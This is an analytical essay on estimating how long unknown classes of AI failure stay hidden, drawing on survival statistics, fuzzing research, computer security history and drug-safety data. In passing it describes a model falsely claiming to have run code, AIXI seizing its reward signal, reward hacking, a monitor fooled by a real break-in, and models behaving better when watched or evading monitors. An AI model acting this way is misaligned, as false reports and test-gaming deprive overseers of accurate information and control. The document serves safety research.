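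Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, also tested their method on natural behaviours. One was a Qwen model's tendency to claim it had run code when it hadn't, which ordinary test questions didn't reveal. They trained the model on examples of this behaviour but let only a small share of its adjustable values change, on the theory that a model picks up a behaviour faster if it already has the tendency. With 5 percent of the values free to change, the model reached 64 percent of the score it got when all of them could change. It reached 0 percent for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in this model.

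This method avoids one limit of audits, because the auditor doesn't need to guess which situation triggers the behaviour. But the auditor still has to think of the behaviour to supply examples of it.

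## What known lags say about unknown classes

The obvious way to estimate how many attack classes are still hidden is to start from the lags of known classes, but those lags are a biased sample. Right truncation skews the sample toward short lags, especially in young systems, while a preference for striking cases skews histories of older systems toward long ones.

### Survival curves and discovery rates

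A survival curve shows the share of attack classes still hidden at each age of their enabling features. It starts at 100 percent and falls as people discover the classes. The discovery rate is the chance that someone will find a given hidden class in the coming year.

If the discovery rate never changes, the lags follow an exponential distribution, and the survival curve has a simple formula:

`share still hidden = exp(-t/m)`

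Here t is the age of the feature in years, m is the average lag, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. If the average lag is 10 years, 90 percent of classes are still hidden after one year, 37 percent after ten and 14 percent after twenty.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits the lifetimes of single flaws better than a power law does. Under a power law, the discovery rate keeps falling and some flaws survive for a very long time. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) assumes a power law, and in its model three of the four kinds of searcher are still finding flaws in a program after ten years. The two curves differ most for the longest lifetimes, where there is the least evidence. The exponential fit is good up to about 5,000 days, or 14 years, but few projects have enough older code to show what happens after that.

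### Right truncation

A discovery lag, like the lifetime of a flaw, can enter the data only after it has ended. Epidemiologists often face the same problem when they estimate delays while an epidemic is still growing. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates it with 304 people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in this sample only if they died within about five days. The average time from first symptoms to death in the sample was 7.1 days. After adjustment for the missing longer delays, one common model gave averages of 19 to 36 days, depending on how it was fitted.

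Even a modest correction can matter. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which correcting for truncation raised the average incubation period of COVID-19 from 3.49 to 4.69 days and the quarantine needed to cover 99 percent of cases from 10 days to 14.

Researchers can correct part of the bias without assuming any particular curve. They work backwards from the longest lag, and at each step use only the cases that had enough time to show a lag of that length. Suppose people have found 15 attack classes:

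- Five come from features that are four years old. People found three of these in the first two years, one in the third and one in the fourth.
- Four come from features that are three years old. People found three in the first two years and one in the third.
- Six come from features that are two years old, so people must have found them all within two years.

A simple count puts 12 of the 15 discoveries, or 80 percent, in the first two years. But only the four-year-old features could have produced a discovery in the fourth year, and one of their five classes did take that long. Apart from that one, the two older groups have eight classes, two of which took until the third year. The corrected share is therefore

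`(1 - 1/5) × (1 - 2/8) = 0.6`

or 60 percent. This is a share of the classes that take at most four years to find. The observed lags contain no information about how many classes take longer, so to estimate that, researchers have to assume a shape for the rest of the curve.

That assumption can determine the answer. Seaman and colleagues tried different models and fitting methods, and their estimates of the share of eventual deaths that came more than 30 days after the first symptoms ranged from 21 to 88 percent. The two types of curve they used differed much less over the shorter delays, where they could compare them with the data, so a good fit to short lags is little reason to trust a forecast of long ones.

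*Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) avoided the problem by using outside information. Researchers already knew a lot about when gay men in the city had caught HIV, so they could work out which delays would produce the recorded diagnoses. The median delay was an estimated 9.8 years, longer than doctors had known about the disease. To do the same for attack classes, researchers would need to know how many classes each feature had created, including the hidden ones, which is what they are trying to find out.

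### The bias toward famous cases

A preference for striking stories has the opposite effect. Suppose that real lags average three years, that the discovery rate is constant, and that writers are twice as likely to mention a case if its lag is twice as long. The cases they mention will then average six years. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this preference is, so there is no reliable way to correct for it. A fairer sample would include cases regardless of their lag, for example by dating every entry in a catalogue of weakness types.

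The two biases may not cancel out. Truncation is worst for recent features, including those of language models, while the preference for long lags mostly affects older cases such as Spectre. Averaging the recent and older cases would therefore not give a reliable estimate.

### An illustration with assumed numbers

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that every enabling feature is exactly 4 years old, that the discovery rate is constant, and that people have found 10 classes so far. If a is the age of the features and m the true average lag, then

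`share found = 1 - exp(-a/m)`

`average observed lag = m - a/(exp(a/m) - 1)`

| True average lag (assumed) | Share found after 4 years | Average observed lag | Classes still hidden if 10 are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 86% | 1.4 years | Between 1 and 2 |
| 10 years | 33% | 1.9 years | About 20 |
| 100 years | 4% | 2.0 years | About 245 |

The observed lags are similar in all three rows, but the number of hidden classes differs by a factor of more than a hundred. When discoveries are very slow, the few that happen in the first four years are spread almost evenly across that period, so their average lag is close to two years. Under these assumptions, the expected average of the observed lags can't exceed two years, however long the true average is.

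With only 10 known classes, chance typically moves the observed average by about a third of a year in either direction, which is too much to distinguish a true average of 2 years from one of 10 years with any confidence. Distinguishing them with a 5 percent risk of error either way would take about 50 known classes, but there are only nine language model cases, with a median lag of 15 months.

Waiting would help more. Suppose people keep searching the same features for another four years. They should find one or two more classes if the true average lag is 2 years, and about seven if it is 10 years. This test works only if they leave out classes that come from newer features.

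A slowdown in discoveries can still mislead if some classes are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are 100 classes, of which 50 have an average lag of 1 year and 50 have an average lag of 20 years. People find about 34 in the first year but only 4 in the fourth. Someone who assumed the same constant discovery rate for every class would conclude that about 3 classes were left after the fourth year, when there were 42.

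### Search effort instead of calendar time

Years are a poor measure of how hard people have looked for flaws. A feature that ten people examine for a year may get more scrutiny than one that one person examines for five years. Some researchers therefore measure lags in units of effort. *Raise or Check?* (2026), a study of how long to keep fuzzing a program, counts the daily fuzzing sessions between a flaw's introduction and its detection. One strategy it tested found 107 flaws in 18,861 extra sessions, or about 176 sessions per flaw.

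Effort can change the forecast a great deal if it grows quickly. Suppose a class takes 10 years to find at the starting level of effort, and effort doubles every year. Because it grows throughout each year, the first year contains about 1.4 years' worth of effort at the starting level, the second 2.9 and the third 5.8. That adds up to 10.1, so people find the class after about three calendar years. In general,

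`calendar years = log2(1 + 0.69 × years of effort needed)`

where log2 is the number of doublings. A class that needs 100 years of effort would take only about six calendar years.

In the earlier illustration, if effort doubles every year, four calendar years contain about 22 years' worth at the starting level. If classes need 10 years of effort on average, people will have found 89 percent of them by then instead of 33 percent. With 10 known classes, only about one would still be hidden. Yearly doubling is an assumption, and total spending on AI safety or security would be a poor check on it, because most of that effort may go into looking for known problems.

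More effort of the same kind also has limits. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used data from almost three hundred programs to work out what fuzzers would find with more machines. Doubling the machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws, but each additional flaw found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines again. In their example, Google finds nothing new in a month with 25,000 machines, but five critical flaws with 2.5 million. After Google fixes these, an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most about a 15 percent chance of finding another in a month.

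These results are compatible with the three-year calculation, which concerns a single class that takes a known amount of effort to find. In a collection of flaws of varying difficulty, searchers find the easy ones first. Under Böhme and Falk's law, doubling the effort every year would yield a roughly steady number of new flaws a year. If effort then stopped growing, discoveries would slow even though plenty of flaws remained. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention earlier evidence that when discoveries in a program decline, the cause may be reduced searching rather than a shortage of flaws.

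Effort-adjusted lags can't predict when a class will be found if the idea needed to find it doesn't exist yet. A thousand more people testing processors in the usual way in 1998 would not have found Spectre. Ordinary effort should be counted only from the point when the necessary idea exists. Before then, extra effort helps only if some of it goes into inventing new techniques. A new method can also suddenly make old estimates useless. Böhme and Falk's law describes the effect of adding machines to the same fuzzer, so it could not have predicted the old flaws that language models found in 2026.

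### Every new feature starts its own clock

A product can be much older than its riskiest feature. If a chat service has run safely for four years but gained the ability to send emails last month, people have had one month to discover what can go wrong with the emails. When a danger requires two features together, such as reading web pages and using tools, the time people have had to discover it starts when the second feature is added.

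The estimates of hidden classes rise if some of the features are less than four years old. Suppose the classes are spread equally over features that are one, two, three and four years old, and that people again know of 10. If the true average lag is 2 years, about 5 classes are still hidden, compared with fewer than 2 when all the features were four years old. If the average is 10 years, about 36 are hidden instead of 20.

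Rapid growth makes truncation worse. In a fast-growing epidemic, most infections are recent, so most of the delays observed so far are short. Charniga and colleagues cite simulations and case studies in which ignoring truncation underestimated the average delay by up to 50 percent. Developers who add more features each year create the same problem, because a growing share of the features is too new to have shown long lags.

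### Classes that share a cause

The calculations so far treat each discovery as independent, but one discovery often leads to others. Alexopoulos and colleagues list new classes, new tools and newly examined parts of the code as causes of bursts of discoveries. Finding one class can also lead to finding another. Indirect prompt injection followed so closely from prompt injection that its sixteen-day lag is no guide to how long an unrelated class would stay hidden.

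Ten related lags are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent ones. In the extreme case, where a single new technique exposed all ten attack classes, the lags mostly measure how long that technique took to invent.

Shared causes also make a year without discoveries weaker evidence that few classes remain hidden. Suppose 20 classes are hidden, each with an average lag of 10 years. If they are independent, people should find about two a year, and the chance of finding none in a given year is about 14 percent. If all 20 depend on one missing technique, which will take 10 years on average to invent, that chance is about 90 percent. An observer would see nothing for years, then a rush of discoveries like the one after Spectre.

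### Estimates from rare finds

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes another approach, which doesn't need lags. It treats a fuzzer as an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and the route it takes through the program's code is its species. If the ecologist has caught many species only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen.

Alan Turing developed a formula for this while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and it now carries his name and that of his colleague I. J. Good:

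`chance that the next input takes a new path = paths seen once / inputs tried`

Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours that chance was less than 1 in a million. The fuzzer had caused no crashes, and any crash would have counted as a new path, so the chance of a new path was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would crash the program.

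A second formula, known as Chao1, estimates how many species exist in total:

`total = paths seen + (paths seen once)² / (2 × paths seen twice)`

At 12 hours the fuzzer had reached 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, and the estimated total was about 6,370. After a week it had reached 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the early one was about 18 percent too high. Both are still far better than an estimate based on the time since the last new path, which Böhme found could change by a factor of ten thousand within minutes.

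These estimates assume that the chance of hitting each path stays roughly constant. This isn't true of many fuzzers, because they build new inputs from earlier ones that produced interesting results. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the chance of discovering a specific error therefore rises during the search, and developed new estimators to account for this.

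The estimates also cover only what the fuzzer can try. If it never produces inputs above a certain size, the estimates leave out every flaw that needs a larger input. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about which flaws remain undiscovered. It argues that successive results aren't independent, and that researchers often can't tell whether two crashes have the same cause. Counting paths, as Böhme does, avoids much of the second problem because a program can identify paths automatically, but it doesn't solve the first.

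AI developers could try the same method on failure classes if they kept every report, including duplicates. Suppose a developer has 200 independent reports of serious failures, and 6 of them each describe a class that appears in no other report. The chance that the next report reveals a new class would be about 3 percent. Public records are unsuitable for this because they mostly keep the first report of a class and drop the rest, which makes almost every class look rare. Even a complete set of reports covers only what the people who sent them were doing. Customers who only chat with a model could send a million reports without revealing emergent misalignment, which appears after somebody fine-tunes the model.

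## Whether computer security is a fair comparison for AI

Forecasting how long the next AI failure class will stay hidden requires choosing a set of past cases to learn from, called the reference class. Every case belongs to many possible sets, which can give very different answers, and no formula determines which one to use. An insurer estimating how long a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will live could look at smokers or at marathon runners. Other 60-year-old marathon runners who smoke would be the closest match, but there may be only a handful of them.

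The nine language model attack classes that can be dated had a median lag of 15 months. Many attack classes in computer security had lags of one to six years, and Spectre's was 22 years. The language model cases are the most similar to future attacks on AI, but they are few and all recent. Computer security has far more cases and a longer record, which is useful only if AI systems fail in similar ways and people find those failures similarly.

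### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early research group on the dangers of advanced AI, has long argued that AI developers need to think like security experts. An example in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) shows why ordinary use may never reveal a flaw.

Suppose a program accepts one-kilobyte inputs. There are 2^8,000 of them, or about 10^2,400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, about one random input in 10^2,300 will do so. At a billion inputs a second, ordinary use would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program and looks for a bad input may well find one.

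Yudkowsky thinks the searching matters more than the hostility, because any process that selects strongly for a result can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives the example of AIXI, a mathematical design for an AI that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would control the signal and use it to train the AI. Nick Hay, a student of his, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal. AIXI would still be working as defined, like the processors vulnerable to Spectre.

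The MIRI dialogue also distinguishes ordinary paranoia from a security mindset. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines attackers trying to read a file of passwords, and hides the file well. One with a security mindset dislikes having to assume that nobody can read the file, so she stores only a hash of each password, a number that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to turn back into it. A thief who gets the file still doesn't have the passwords.

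The case histories support this part of the argument well. Spectre, the timing attacks and the padding oracles each depended on something experts had left out of their assumptions, and imagining more attackers of the familiar kinds would not have helped experts foresee them.

Yudkowsky also wants designers to remove oddities that look harmless. Some companies used to send email from donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received them all, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Side-channel researchers made a similar mistake when they treated the traces of speculative execution as noise.

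*Security Mindset*, a 2022 essay by someone who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, argues from experience that a system will have any kind of failure its designers don't deliberately protect it against, and that people probably can't list even all the categories of failure beforehand. The author used to ask software teams to think of at least three ways to abuse every new feature.

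The essay gives a more pessimistic view of repairs. One organisation had the same flaw in its website every year, because it kept blocking the latest attack the author had reported instead of fixing the cause. The industry needed a great many examples of that flaw to understand the right fix. The author doubts that AI developers will see several real examples of each failure class, because the first serious one could be fatal.

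These arguments are about how hard it is to build a safe system. They support the existence of hidden failure classes better than any particular lag, and none includes an estimate in years. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, suggests one reason for longer lags in AI. People who build a very new kind of system have to invent their own best practices instead of looking them up, as they could for an ordinary website.

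### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope, who researches AI alignment (making AI act as people intend), rejected the comparison in 2023. He argued that most fields are unlike computer security, and that machine learning is strange enough that intuitions from any other field may mislead. For example, engineers can often swap parts of a model without breaking it, which they would not expect of a rocket. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent.

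Pope argued mainly that training has no adversary. If a security product blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will soon concentrate on the remaining 1 percent, and the product becomes nearly useless. The training process won't seek out failures in this way when a training method gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time. Pope accepted that some users attack models after release, but he replied that the model isn't trying to help them and that people with good values can also break under torture or starvation. He thought that children are a better guide than computer security to how an AI acquires values, and that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children.

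Pope's critics replied that with AI, the product itself is intelligent. One agreed that training is neutral but described it as a search for whatever scores well, so developers have to check whether they want what the search will find. If training produces an AI with bad goals, that AI may look for ways around its restrictions. Pope agreed that such an AI would be an adversary but didn't think this future possibility made current training adversarial. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how often training would produce such an AI.

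Another sceptic complained that people notice security's failures and overlook its successes. An expert who warns of twenty dangers gets credit for the few that happen, and people forget the rest. This is a fair criticism of case histories too.

Later events gave each side some support. Reward hacking arose in Anthropic's models because the training process rewarded shortcuts, without any hostile user or hostile model. But Anthropic once caught it early enough to undo it with little effort, which seems closer to the ordinary engineering problem that Pope expected.

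The debate was mostly about whether developers will succeed in making AI safe, and much less about how soon anyone will notice if they fail. An adversary makes a system harder to secure but also finds its flaws. If Pope is right that training has no adversary, safe AI should be easier to build, but any failures may take longer to find.

### Differences that change the lag

A researcher who suspects a flaw in ordinary software can often read the code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that were set by training and that nobody chose individually. Most questions also have no document that defines the right answer, so people may take a symptom of a serious failure for an ordinary mistake. Failures that come from training should therefore stay hidden longer. These differences matter less for attacks through the input, which anyone can try by typing. Models also differ less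 from processors than from software, because outsiders couldn't read the chip designs, and chipmakers' own specification led them to ignore timing.

Developers also replace AI models within months but keep the basic design. Suppose that failures peculiar to one model take two years to find on average, at a constant discovery rate, and that people use each model for six months. They would find only 22 percent of these failures while the model was in use. The lags for those failures would all be under six months, so such failures would look quick to find even though most were never found.

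A failure class that comes from a feature shared by successive models survives when one model replaces another. Prompt injection, for example, has outlasted GPT-3 by years. If four models in a row have the feature, people have two years to find the class, and their chance of finding it rises to 63 percent. Rapid replacement therefore changes how long such a class stays hidden only slightly, although testers lose some time getting to know each new model.

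More than a billion people use AI, which should greatly shorten some lags. If users send ten billion messages a day, a failure that happens once in a billion messages happens ten times a day. But a different person sees each odd answer and has no reason to connect it with the other nine. Heavy use exposes failures that users can recognise and care enough to report. It does little to expose failures that need a very unusual input, as in Yudkowsky's example, or that appear only after fine-tuning. GPT-3 was in heavy use for more than a year before anyone is known to have reported prompt injection.

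AI now does much of the searching, and its success with decades-old software flaws suggests that many lags will become shorter. The gain will probably be largest where a searcher can easily tell when it has found something. Pope noted that computer security has clear signs that somebody has broken a system, which alignment often lacks. Slightly biased advice is harder to recognise than a crash because it may look like a reasonable opinion. AI searchers may also share the blind spots of the models they examine, as Anthropic's monitor did when it accepted that a real break-in was a simulation.

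Fewer people have a reason to look for a failure that needs no attacker. This may help explain why the three language model classes that came from training took longer to find than the other six. The discovery dates for these failures may be more reliable, though. An intelligence agency could benefit from keeping a processor attack secret for a decade, but it would gain little from hiding that a model flatters its users. A developer might still keep quiet to protect its reputation.

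### Models that behave differently when watched

A processor doesn't behave better because somebody is testing it. A capable model might, if it can tell a test from real use.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them. It also says that developers can't yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended, and mentions recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

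The institute also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute still considers monitoring useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts from imperfect indirect measures that the written reasoning of more intelligent models will be harder to monitor.

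A model that recognises only some tests could still lengthen the lag considerably. Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 100 realistic tasks. A tester who runs 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 26 percent. If it recognises every test, more testing of the same kind won't reveal the failure, and somebody has to notice it in real use.

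This can happen without the model intending any deception. It may have learned to behave well on inputs that look like tests because its developers corrected it on those inputs. Of all the differences between AI and computer security, this one could do the most to lengthen the time a failure class stays hidden, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

### Drugs as another reference class

New medicines can also cause harm that nobody noticed in testing, with no attacker involved. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. It counts safety withdrawals, FDA safety announcements and new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32 percent) had at least one such event. The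 median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and half of the first events came between 2.5 and 6 years after approval.

Drugs resemble trained models because their makers discover many of their effects by trying them out. MDedge reports that most of the main trials before approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has only an 18 percent chance of including at least one case, and doctors might not realise the drug caused it.

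The drug sample is better than the case histories from computer security because it includes the 151 drugs with no recorded safety event. A similar study of AI would need a list of every major feature that developers have added to language models, whether or not anything went wrong. Nobody seems to have made such a list. With one, the study could report what share of features led to a serious failure class within, say, five years.

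Downing and colleagues also found that safety events were about twice as frequent for drugs that the FDA had approved through its accelerated programme or close to its own deadline. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many events as the others, perhaps because the FDA decides the clearest cases fastest. For AI, the time a developer spends on testing before release may likewise be a poor guide to what the tests missed.

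The measured lag depends on what counts as a safety problem and how long researchers follow the drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and includes less serious warnings. The FDA took safety action on 69 percent of them, after a median of 2.2 years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study with 25 years of follow-up, in which half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years. The studies cover different drugs, but part of the gap is probably because shorter follow-up misses problems that appear later.

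New warnings become rarer as a drug gets older. In *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, 31 of 37 drugs had no change in their number of boxed warnings after the first five years. Several years without new problems are therefore somewhat reassuring about a drug, whose formula stays the same, but less so about an AI product, because its developer keeps adding features.

The comparison has other limits. A chat service can gain more users in a day than a drug trial has patients, so common failures should show up much sooner. But doctors know how to report a suspected side effect, while a user who finds a new AI failure may not know whom to tell. The FDA may also act well after doctors first suspect a problem, so 4.2 years is closer to the time until mainstream recognition than to the time until a first demonstration.

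A more basic problem is that most drug warnings concern familiar kinds of harm. A new drug that damages the liver, for example, is another case of something doctors already know to check for. The median of 4.2 years is therefore more comparable to the lifetime of a single software flaw, which averages about four years, than to the discovery lag of a whole class. Drugs are the better comparison for failures without an attacker and for estimating how often a tested product has a hidden problem, while computer security is better for how long people can overlook an entire kind of problem.

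### What carries over to AI

AI systems, like computer systems, have hidden classes of failure, whether or not Yudkowsky's wider argument is right. These classes can exist without an adversary or a written specification. Some that have already appeared in language models, such as emergent misalignment, surprised specialists, and the nine known classes are unlikely to be the only ones.

Computer security gives only a rough order of magnitude for lags in AI. For attacks on AI systems, one to several years is a sensible first guess, because the ordinary cases in computer security and most of the language model cases fall in that range. Part of this agreement is due to right truncation. Computer security is a weaker guide to failures that come from training, and the few known cases suggest a longer lag.

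The longest lags in computer security are the hardest to apply to AI. With AI doing much of the searching, it would be surprising if a failure that a searcher can provoke and recognise stayed hidden as long as Spectre did. But a model might behave better when it is being tested, which processors don't do, so the record of computer security can't provide an upper limit on how long such a model's failures could stay hidden.
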